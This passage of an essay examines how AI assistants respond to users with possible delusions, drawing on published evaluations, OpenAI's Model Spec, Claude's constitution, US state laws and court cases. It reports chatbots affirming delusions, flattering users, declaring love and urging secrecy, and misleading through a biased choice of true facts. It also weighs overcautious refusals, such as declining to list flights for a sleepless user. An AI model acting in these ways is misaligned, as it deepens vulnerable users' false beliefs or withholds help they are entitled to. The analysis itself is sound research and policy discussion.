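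This suggests that a model needs guidance on how to respond to a delusion as well as a warning that one may be present. A fixed safety instruction also increased how often the models suggested help. It required no judgement about the user, so it carried no risk of a false accusation, but it did not clearly reduce confirmation of delusions. The invented users had beliefs about sentient AI, emotional dependence on AI and spiritual missions. None had a persecutory delusion, so the results provide little evidence about the case of the man and his neighbours.

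### The same model in the app and through a developer's connection

Researchers usually test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send messages directly to a model. Most people use an app or website, which may add instructions and filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of access by running 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. A model played the user, and two research assistants graded every reply.

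ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 behaved slightly worse on the website than through the API. ChatGPT-4o still showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5 on the website. But ChatGPT-5 flattered the user about once per reply.

On the website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested help about equally often, but at different times. ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less as the conversation grew stranger, while ChatGPT-5 did so more towards the end, a difference that an average over the whole conversation would not show.

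Results also went out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5, tested through the API, showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025, and about ten times as much helpful as harmful behaviour in October. Their sample was small and their two graders agreed only moderately, but the reversal is still a reason to treat every score here as specific to when it was measured, particularly since the newest models in these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

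### Tests that disagree about a good reply

Suppose an assistant tells the man, "I don't think your neighbours are poisoning you." Kirgis and colleagues would count this as helpful pushback, and *"AI Psychosis" in Context* would give it credit for testing reality. But the reply would fail one of the seven safety criteria that Reese, Haimes and colleagues developed with clinicians in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026).

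Under those criteria, a reply is unsafe if it challenges a delusion, asks about the belief's content or consequences, or gives any practical advice beyond seeking professional help. Reese and colleagues reason that challenging a delusion may lead users to look for more evidence for it, and that nobody has shown that models can safely advise people with psychosis. Their caution is defensible, since a chatbot isn't a psychiatrist. But the psychiatrist who asked about the worms would also fail these criteria, and Reese and colleagues themselves say that clinical guidelines recommend encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and consider other explanations.

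No trial shows which standard is better for users, because these studies score replies and not what happens to people afterwards. Most use simulated users. Even *DelusionEval*, which uses real conversation histories, discards each new reply after scoring it, so the user never answers. A model could score perfectly by suggesting a doctor to people who would never go to one. In one of Kirgis and colleagues' conversations, the simulated user kept typing when a real person might have stopped, claiming to be in an ambulance and then in hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded positively throughout.

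### Why not lying isn't enough

Requiring assistants to state only facts may not avoid this choice. In the mathematical model of Chandra and colleagues, a sycophantic chatbot could still mislead a user by choosing which true facts to report. The model also shows who is most at risk. Suppose again that each of the chatbot's two facts has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and that the chatbot reports the one that suits the opinion the user has just stated.

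1. If she states the false view, the chatbot has a true fact to support it 64% of the time.
2. If she states the true view, the chatbot reports a misleading fact only when both facts mislead, which is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16% of the time.
3. If her confidence in the false view is *p*, she states it with probability *p*. The chance that the next report misleads her is then 0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*), which equals 0.16 + 0.48*p*.
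4. This chance exceeds one half when *p* is greater than 0.34/0.48, or about 71%.

An undecided user hears a misleading fact 40% of the time, the same rate as from an impartial chatbot, and the evidence tends to lead her to the truth. Once she is more than 71% sure of the falsehood, true statements tend to strengthen her belief in it. So a truthful chatbot can seem harmless when tested by someone with no strong opinion, yet harm a user who is already convinced of something false.

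Warning users helps, but a biased selection of facts is hard to detect. In the simulations, warned users spotted a chatbot that flattered them constantly and learned to discount it, but they were more vulnerable to one that flattered them only sometimes. A chatbot limited to true statements misled them more often than one that also made things up, probably because its bias was harder to spot.

The remedy is for the assistant to choose the facts it would give to someone who had expressed no opinion, whether it agrees or disagrees with the user. If the man's neighbours really were poisoning him, a chatbot that always looked for a fact in the neighbours' favour would still find one 64% of the time. An honest reply would mention both that such poisonings are rare and that a laboratory could detect one.

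### What an assistant owes after helping to build a belief

Under ordinary moral rules, someone who gives a stranger wrong directions has more reason than a bystander to run after him and correct them. An assistant that told a user her theory was sound, or that it loved her, seems to have a similar duty to correct what it said. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, the safer models often did so. Claude stopped the conversation, dropped the conscious persona it had adopted and admitted that it had helped to build the delusion. GPT-5.2 sometimes apologised too, but at other times it recast its earlier claims as metaphors. A user who had taken those claims literally might feel that it was denying what it had said.

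An admission also works differently from a counterargument. Suppose that invented reports from Chandra and colleagues' chatbot have taken the user from even odds to 99% confidence. Undoing this with new evidence would take about twelve more reports for the truth than against it. But if she learns that the chatbot made up the earlier reports, she can disregard them all. Real people may not do this completely, since psychologists have found that claims often keep influencing people after a retraction. Still, it makes sense for the assistant to take back what it said before offering new evidence.

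A special duty is open to several objections. An assistant may not know what it said last month, and the current model may have replaced the one that said it. The models that apologised to Lee hadn't written the original conversation. A man who fears persecution could take a confession as proof that someone had tampered with the assistant. An emotional apology might also deepen an attachment. Claude's replies were warmest with the full history, and nobody knows whether that warmth would have helped Lee listen or made him more dependent.

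These objections affect how an assistant should make the correction more than whether it should. A model that has inherited the conversation from another can say "earlier replies in this conversation were wrong" without pretending to remember writing them, and the company remains responsible for both models. The assistant should name each false claim, say why it was unreliable and mention any plan that depends on it. In the proof case, it could tell the amateur that it called his proof correct without checking the central step, and that he shouldn't resign based on that verdict.

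The assistant's duty to correct its own statements doesn't give it a greater right to press the user until he agrees, because having misled him makes it less fit to manage his beliefs. After a clear correction, he may still believe the claim for reasons of his own.

### What resisting and redirecting can do

Of the three responses, only resisting gives the user the assistant's opinion and the reasons for it. It is most useful when the user has asked for that opinion, when the assistant has misled him, or when someone can check the claim. However, the assistant may be wrong, and the user may stop listening. A short reply limits both risks and leaves him free to ask for more.

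Redirecting to sleep, food or fear is useful whether or not the belief is true. A man who feels ill has reason to see a doctor whether the cause is poison or psychosis. Redirecting also fits the Feeling Safe approach of treating worry and sleeplessness before testing the belief. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* suggests another gentle method, explaining that stress, such as that of a divorce, can cause breathing difficulties. This is easier for a clinician who has examined the patient. An assistant that offers the same explanation could dismiss a real physical illness.

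But redirecting can become evasive. If the man asks three times whether the assistant believes him and each time it asks about his sleep, he will probably guess the answer and trust the assistant less for hiding it. A suggestion to see a professional can also serve mainly to end an awkward exchange. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* acknowledges that it can't determine whether users follow such suggestions.

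### Refusing to talk and refusing to help

An assistant can refuse to discuss a belief, or it can discuss the belief but refuse to help the user act on it. The second refusal is much easier to justify. For example, a man who is afraid of his neighbours can tell the assistant everything he fears about them, even if it declines to write the warning he wants. The refusal prevents one harmful act and still leaves him someone to talk to.

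A refusal can still do damage if it gives the wrong reason. Lee asked for a letter telling his family about the simulation, and both Gemini and GPT-5.2 declined to write it. Gemini explained that his relatives would see a breakdown and might try to medicate him or lock him up, which gave him a reason to hide from the people most able to help. GPT-5.2 refused in a much better way. It said it couldn't present the simulation as literal truth and offered a different letter, saying that his thoughts had become frightening and that he needed support. But this letter expressed doubts that a convinced user might not have, so an assistant should ask whether the words are true for him before suggesting that he send them.

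Refusing to talk at all stops the assistant from adding to the delusion, and it may be the safest option for a model that its developer knows is unreliable in long conversations. It could also interrupt an obsession, as a friend might by saying that it's late and they should both go to bed.

The main worry about refusing is that it abandons someone who has nobody else, or sends him to a worse system. In *DelusionEval*, 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 70.0% of Grok 4.20's. As a rough illustration, suppose GPT-5.4 refused to talk to many users whose conversations resembled the ones in that test. If more than about 22% of them moved to Grok and wrote as much there, the group would receive more delusional replies in total than if GPT-5.4 had kept talking to them.

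Nobody has measured how many users switch to another chatbot after a refusal, and switching isn't always harmful. Allan Brooks stopped believing in his supposed discoveries after taking them to a second chatbot. Refusal is also rare at present. In *DelusionEval*, a classifier labelled 5.4% of replies as refusals. The worry is therefore strongest when an assistant ends the conversation without explaining why or suggesting someone else to talk to, and weaker when it declines one subject for the evening but stays available for others.

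### Replies to the man and to the companion user

Suppose the woman in the companion case now wants a cover story for her sister, who has noticed how late she stays up. The table compares replies to her and to the man.

| Response | Neighbour case | Companion case |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | "A bitter taste has many causes, and nothing you've described points to your neighbours." | "I told you that I love you. I had no basis for saying that, and I shouldn't have." |
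| Redirect | "Are you managing to eat and drink? If you feel ill, a doctor should see you whatever the cause." | "You've been up until three most nights. What are the evenings like when we don't talk?" |
| Refuse to help | "I won't write a final warning, but I can help you ask the landlord for a water test." | "I won't make up a story for your sister." |
| Refuse to talk | "I can't discuss your neighbours." | "I can't continue this conversation." |

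Of the one-sentence responses to the man, refusing to help does the most good, because it keeps the assistant from helping with a possible threat and gives him a safer way to pursue the same complaint. Resisting tells him the assistant's view, but it won't stop him from writing the letter himself. Redirecting could reveal that he has stopped eating. If the assistant refused to talk, it wouldn't find out about that or about any plan to hurt someone.

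A good reply could combine three of them: "I won't write a final warning, because it could sound like a threat. I don't share your view of your neighbours, and I won't keep arguing about it. A laboratory can test your water, and I can help you arrange that. Have you been able to eat and drink today?" If he is right about the poison, the test helps him prove it. If he is deluded, the test may not reassure him, since he could decide that the neighbours had bribed the laboratory, and even suggesting a test may make the danger seem more real. Those risks are worth accepting to avoid dismissing a complaint the assistant can't check. The reply would fail Reese and colleagues' criteria because it questions his belief, offers practical advice and continues the conversation.

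The woman's case is different because the assistant's own words are part of the belief. Redirecting alone would leave its declaration of love uncorrected, so it has to resist at least once. It is harder to decide how firmly it should deny being conscious. When asked about its feelings with no conversation history, Claude Opus 4.5 said that it was uncertain, and *"AI Psychosis" in Context* criticises such answers as too equivocal for a vulnerable user. With the history, Claude stated plainly that it was only reflecting Lee's ideas back to him. The plainer answer is probably kinder, but an assistant shouldn't claim more certainty just because the listener is fragile. It can avoid the problem by saying that its declaration of love was not based on any evidence that it could love her, which is true on any view of consciousness.

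Ending the conversation would be the harshest reply, since she may have told nobody else. A better one would be: "I told you that I love you and that we should keep this secret. Both were wrong. I said those things because they fitted our conversation, without checking that they were true. I won't invent a story for your sister, and you don't owe me any secrecy. You can still talk to me about this or anything else." The assistant should mention secrecy only if it did suggest it. It doesn't ask her to agree, and she can keep talking to it whatever she believes.

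## Who should set the thresholds

Companies currently decide how sure an assistant must be before it questions a belief, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each deluded user it helps. They set these thresholds partly in public documents and partly through training that outsiders can't inspect.

### OpenAI's rule on delusions and mania

OpenAI (2025) added a rule on delusions and mania to the 27 October version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Under the rule, which OpenAI illustrates with three examples, the assistant should affirm a user's feelings "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress. The rule has root authority, so neither users nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can switch it off.

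| What the user writes | What the approved reply does |
|---|---|
| Newscasters can read his thoughts (he shows no distress) | Suggests that the pattern may be a coincidence and asks about times when it didn't hold |
| Newscasters are reading his thoughts, this is stressing him, and he wants to know why they target him | Declines to explain the targeting, mentions stress as a possible cause and suggests a clinician or someone he trusts |
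| He feels incredible after two nights without sleep and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow | Encourages him to rest and talk to a professional or a loved one, and lists no flights |

The user holds the same belief in the first two examples, and the assistant moves from exploring it to suggesting a clinician when the user is distressed. The assistant intervenes most in the Iceland example, because it withholds a legal, ordinary service based on one excited message. That could save a man in a manic episode from an expensive mistake, but the assistant would also refuse a happy traveller with insomnia.

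None of these users has asked the assistant not to argue. Under the rule, the man in the neighbour case can't make the assistant agree by asking it to, but it doesn't have to contradict him either. OpenAI's examples differ on how openly the assistant should contradict a user. In the reply about newscasters, it only hints at doubt, while in the model answer OpenAI published the same day, it flatly tells a user that no aircraft can steal his thoughts.

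Other parts of the 2025 Spec limit the assistant's options. When users discuss their mental health, it should not diagnose them and should "never change or quit the conversation", which rules out refusing to talk. It should also never ask about a user's intent to decide whether to refuse a request. Read strictly, this would stop it from asking the man what he'll do if his neighbours ignore the letter, although his answer would be the best evidence of danger it could get. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on another root-level section about keeping users connected to other people. An assistant that encouraged the secrecy in the companion case would violate that section.

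OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update on handling false or unsupported premises. The version of 29 October 2026 is organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

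Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new version that warns against paternalism. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". The model may point out something the user could regret, but it shouldn't treat what it predicts he will decide as something he has already decided. So in the companion case, it couldn't override the woman's wishes because it thinks she would want the truth if she were calmer. Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, which leaves the model without guidance on difficult cases.

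### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train Claude, Askell and Carlsmith rely more on judgement than on rules. They accept that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they think rigid rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. One of their examples is a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. They also want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them, and they think excessive caution has real downsides.

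Under the constitution, Claude should care about a user's long-term wellbeing and not encourage dependence that the user wouldn't endorse on reflection. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally favor their autonomy. It may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling the user how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

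These principles rule out covert steering in all four cases, and they favour helping the woman in the prophet case to fast more safely. But they don't specify how many sleepless nights she must have before her wellbeing should outweigh her autonomy. Anthropic's system prompts are more specific about warning signs, but leave the judgement to Claude.

OpenAI's approach is easier to check because an outsider can compare a reply with the Iceland example. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people could not debate where a model should draw its lines. Anthropic's approach may still work better for a user who resembles none of the examples.

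Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are mainly a list of outputs to avoid, such as instructions for suicide. Companies also differ in ways their written rules don't show. In *DelusionEval*, Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour more than four times as often as GPT-5.4, so a user's treatment depends heavily on which company's chatbot he uses.

### How clinicians took part

In August, Psychiatric Times (2025) welcomed OpenAI's promise to give mental health professionals a much larger role. By October, OpenAI had a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had written ideal replies, analysed or rated the models' replies, or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies about serious mental health situations.

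They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks, because two people who guess will often agree too. The effect depends on how many replies each clinician approves:

1. If each approves half the replies at random, they agree 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 71% is then 21 points above chance, out of a possible 50, or 42% of the possible improvement. A rate of 77% is 54% of it.
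2. If each approves three quarters of the replies at random, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. The same two rates are then only 23% and 39% of the possible improvement.

OpenAI doesn't give the share of replies that clinicians approved, but it calls the agreement among them "fair". A different panel could therefore have trained ChatGPT to respond noticeably differently. OpenAI also chose the clinicians and wrote the guides that define a good reply. Its list of contributors includes no patients, who could have described what it is like to have an illness missed and what it is like to get a false alarm.

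### Companies or clinicians

AI companies have the best data and can act fastest. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations where people sought guidance about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. An outsider would have had great difficulty measuring this. A company can also correct a mistake for every user within weeks.

The main objection to AI companies setting the thresholds is that fear of lawsuits or of losing subscribers can distort their decisions. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't help the user, but OpenAI also judges whether it has kept that promise. It says it doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", but a company that decides which beliefs are "ungrounded" is already close to doing that.

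Clinicians know what happens to people after a delusion takes hold, and they recognise early signs that an engineer would miss. But their experience comes from people who are ill or suspected of being ill. Suppose a sign is five times as common among deluded people as among others. In a ward where half the patients are deluded, a patient with the sign has an 83% chance of being deluded. If 0.07% of ChatGPT users are deluded, a user with the sign has only about a 0.35% chance. A psychiatrist whose instincts come from the ward may therefore know very well how to talk to a deluded user but misjudge how suspicious to be of everyone else.

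### What legislatures have done

Elected legislatures have a better claim than any company to decide how to balance safety against freedom, and their rules also bind careless companies. Several American states have passed laws on chatbots.

| State law | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Illinois, in force since August 2025 | AI may not provide therapy, though licensed professionals may use it for support work; religious counselling is exempt |
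| New York, in force since November 2025 | Companion chatbots need a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind users at least every three hours that they aren't human |
| California, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must identify themselves as artificial if users could be misled, and operators must publish their procedure for suicidal users and, from July 2027, report how many crisis referrals they make |

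Washington and Oregon passed similar laws on companion chatbots in 2026. These laws mostly concern suicide, children and chatbots that pretend to be human. None of the three laws in the table specifies how sure a company must be before its assistant questions an adult's belief. The reminders may not help the woman in the companion case either, since she already knows she is talking to a machine and believes it is conscious. California's reports will include the number of referrals but not how many went to people who didn't need them.

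In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, audits by outsiders who could publish their findings without the company's approval, and direct notice to users who had received harmful outputs. Their letter has no legal force, but attorneys general can sue. The letter uses "delusional" to describe what a chatbot writes, so the officials were asking companies to stop affirming false beliefs, rather than to start talking users out of them.

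Governments given the power to set these thresholds may use it to enforce approved beliefs. New York's vetoed deprogramming bills would have let families enforce such beliefs with a court's help. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for humanlike chatbots. Providers would have to assess users' emotions, using systems that can also detect dissent, and intervene in extreme cases. The same draft forbids content that endangers national security.

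A safer kind of rule could follow the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. A regulator can enforce that without deciding whether a religious belief, such as the belief that God speaks to someone, is true.

### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a law on how chatbots must respond to beliefs would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion from the government. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), leaders of a religious movement collected money by claiming that they could heal the sick. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury could decide whether they sincerely believed this, but not whether it was true. A law that made an assistant tell the woman in the prophet case that God isn't speaking to her would require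 the state to take a position on whether a religious belief is true.

The court has also protected professionals whose work is talking. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), it held that Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors discriminated by viewpoint when applied to a counsellor who only talks with her clients. A state law requiring chatbots to question particular beliefs would probably also discriminate by viewpoint.

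Supporters of regulation reply that a chatbot is a product, and that the maker of a dangerous product is liable for it even if it works through words. In May 2025 the federal judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Even if courts eventually held that it isn't, users would still have their own right to receive information, so the free-speech objection would remain.

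A state can usually require a short factual notice, such as a statement that a chatbot isn't human, and it can punish a company for falsely advertising a chatbot as a therapist. It could probably also require companies to publish their rules. It has the least authority to dictate what an assistant must say about a belief, and rules of that kind are also the most likely to do harm.

### What courts can settle

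Courts examine what happened to a particular person, hear both sides, give reasons for their decisions, and can make a company hand over its records. In November 2025, plaintiffs in seven California suits accused OpenAI of releasing a dangerously agreeable product. Four of the suits concerned suicides, and the plaintiffs in the others included Jacob Irwin and Allan Brooks. A month later, the estate of Suzanne Adams, the mother killed in Old Greenwich, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. These complaints are so far only accusations. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit, which leaves no verdict to guide other companies.

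Lawsuits come after the harm and can take years, by which time the model at issue may no longer exist. They also rarely concern false alarms, because when an assistant wrongly calls someone delusional, that person loses little that a court could measure. A company that set its thresholds based on lawsuits alone would therefore learn little about the harm false alarms do.

### Users, families and the public

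Users know best how much a false alarm would bother them. One might want an assistant to mention any worrying change, another might want it to speak up only when someone's life is at risk, and a setting could record which they prefer. But a user may lower it just as he becomes ill, and a short delay before the change takes effect, like the one for advance statements, would only partly solve this. Most people never change a setting, so whoever chooses the default decides for them. A setting could reasonably control how often the assistant raises a concern, but not whether it affirms a delusion or helps with a threat.

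Families often notice an illness first, because they can compare a person with how he was last year. But they may also mistake disagreement for illness. In 2014 the family of Mubarak Bala, a Nigerian engineer, had him held in a psychiatric ward in Kano after he said he no longer believed in God. Nobody around him shared his view, which met one part of the usual definition of a delusion. A family can give an assistant useful evidence if the user allows it, but it shouldn't set the threshold for an adult. Teenagers are a separate matter, and OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out different principles for users aged 13 to 17.

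Members of the public could also set the thresholds together. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people around the world and compared their views with the Model Spec. Panels like these suit questions of value, such as how many false alarms to accept. The imperfect detector in the earlier example wrongly flags about 16 people for each deluded user it finds. Expertise can't determine whether that is acceptable if the assistant responds by asking flagged users about their sleep, or if the company closes their accounts.

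But a panel is a poor judge of minority beliefs. A random sample of 1,000 people might include no Hare Krishnas, and the majority may overestimate how strange Hare Krishna beliefs are. Organisers would have to recruit extra members from small religions and people who have had psychosis.

The work of setting thresholds could be divided using the formula for acting under doubt, in which the assistant acts only if the probability that the user is deluded is above c / (b + c). Companies and outside researchers can measure how common delusions are and how often a detector is wrong. Clinicians can estimate the benefit, b, of each kind of reply to someone who is deluded. Users and the public are better placed to judge the harm, c, of wrongly treating someone as ill. Legislatures can prohibit methods that no probability would justify, and courts can award people compensation when a company ignores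 these estimates and prohibitions.

### One threshold for many countries

Tanya Luhrmann and colleagues interviewed 60 people with schizophrenia in California, Accra and Chennai, and published the results in 2015. The Americans mostly described their voices as violent and as symptoms of a brain disease. Many of those in Accra and Chennai described voices they knew, such as God or relatives, and often had good relationships with them. So a remark about hearing God means different things in different places, even among people with the same diagnosis.

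An assistant could use one threshold for everyone but weigh the evidence according to the user's community. Talk of witchcraft is little cause for concern where most people believe in it, while four nights without sleep are a warning sign almost anywhere. The assistant shouldn't infer the user's community from their country or language, because a Ghanaian Pentecostal may live in London and an atheist may live in Kano. It can ask whether people the user knows share their beliefs.

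This doesn't solve the whole problem, because b and c also vary. Advice to see a doctor does little good where the nearest psychiatrist is a day's journey away. A false alarm that reaches other people does much more harm where a rumour of mental illness can end an engagement or a job. Both differences raise the threshold. A global company should therefore expect to set different thresholds for referrals in different places, but these differences give it no reason to vary its rules on threats, lying or manipulation.

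Letting each government choose the threshold would be worse than a single imperfect rule. A state that treats a forbidden religion as an illness could then order assistants to help cure it.

### Safeguards that companies could adopt now

Published rules and notice to the user are the easiest safeguards to put in place. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish long documents on how their models should behave, and they could add which signs make an assistant more cautious and what it then does. A user who has read the rules could try to avoid showing those signs, but a man who sincerely believes that his neighbours are poisoning him has little reason to hide it. When a company switches a user to another model or restricts his account, it can tell him so and explain why in one line.

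An appeal can be much simpler than the hearing that commitment law requires. A button that deletes the assistant's stored concern and starts afresh would be enough for an unwelcome remark. If an account is closed, a person who had no part in the decision should review it.

Audits are harder because, according to Kirgis and colleagues, outsiders know little about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has made a start with a set of test scenarios meant to measure how well models follow the Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). But OpenAI is still assessing itself, since it writes the rules, the test and the report. Invented scenarios also can't show how many real users it has wrongly flagged.

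Auditors could measure that with few cases. If they reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen alarms from the imperfect detector, of which about 6% are correct, they could estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points. Missed cases are much harder to find. The detector misses 70 deluded users in a million, so auditors would have to examine about 14,000 unflagged users to find one.

The reviewers' mistakes would matter more than the sample size. If they wrongly judged 5% of the healthy users to be deluded, the share of correct alarms would appear to be nearly 11% instead of 6%. They would also have to read private conversations, so they should see only those that users have agreed to share or that the company has stripped of names. Users who agree may differ from those who don't. Even so, a rough false-alarm rate would be far more informative than none, and a company could publish one every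 quarter.

### Who may be told

Telling someone else that a user seems deluded is among the most serious things an assistant or its maker can do because, unlike a wrong remark that stays in a private chat, a message to a wife or an employer can't be taken back.

Therapists already have a rule for danger to others. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in California, after telling a psychologist that he intended to. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. The psychologist had examined Poddar, but an assistant might have only a few angry messages to judge from, and the user could be writing fiction.

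OpenAI said in August 2025 that its staff review conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and that it may tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not report people at risk of suicide, out of respect for their privacy. In June 2025, OpenAI had banned a user over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police, because it decided the danger wasn't imminent enough. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI later said that under its revised rules it would have told the police.

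Calling the police can also get someone killed. In April 2025 Alexander Taylor, a Florida man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, came to believe that a conscious being he loved had lived inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed it. His father called the police and warned them that his son was ill. Taylor ran at the officers with a knife, and they shot him dead. Reporting the man in the neighbour case would therefore require evidence of a planned attack, not just his belief about the poison or an angry letter.

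When the danger is to the user himself, someone he has chosen is a better person to tell. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional setting that lets an adult name another adult. If automated systems and then human reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm, OpenAI asks that person to check on the user, without sending them the conversation. The user consents in advance, and a false alarm reveals relatively little.

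OpenAI built the feature for self-harm, and extending it to delusions would be difficult. The imperfect detector would flag about 8.5 million of 800 million weekly users. At ten minutes per person, OpenAI would need about 35,000 full-time reviewers to get through one week's alerts. Sending the alerts without review would wrongly alarm the contacts of millions of people. The feature could work for delusions only if users named their own warning signs, such as three nights without sleep, and agreed to a message that mentioned those signs and not a diagnosis.

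Without such an agreement, the assistant should ask the user to tell someone himself and offer to help him find the words. In the companion case, it should not contact the woman's sister, even though the sister is worried and would probably be glad to know. The woman has kept this secret partly because she fears her family's reaction, and discovering that her only confidant had reported her would confirm that fear. But if she says she plans to die to be with the assistant, protecting her life matters more than keeping her secret, and the company's human reviewers should decide whom to call.
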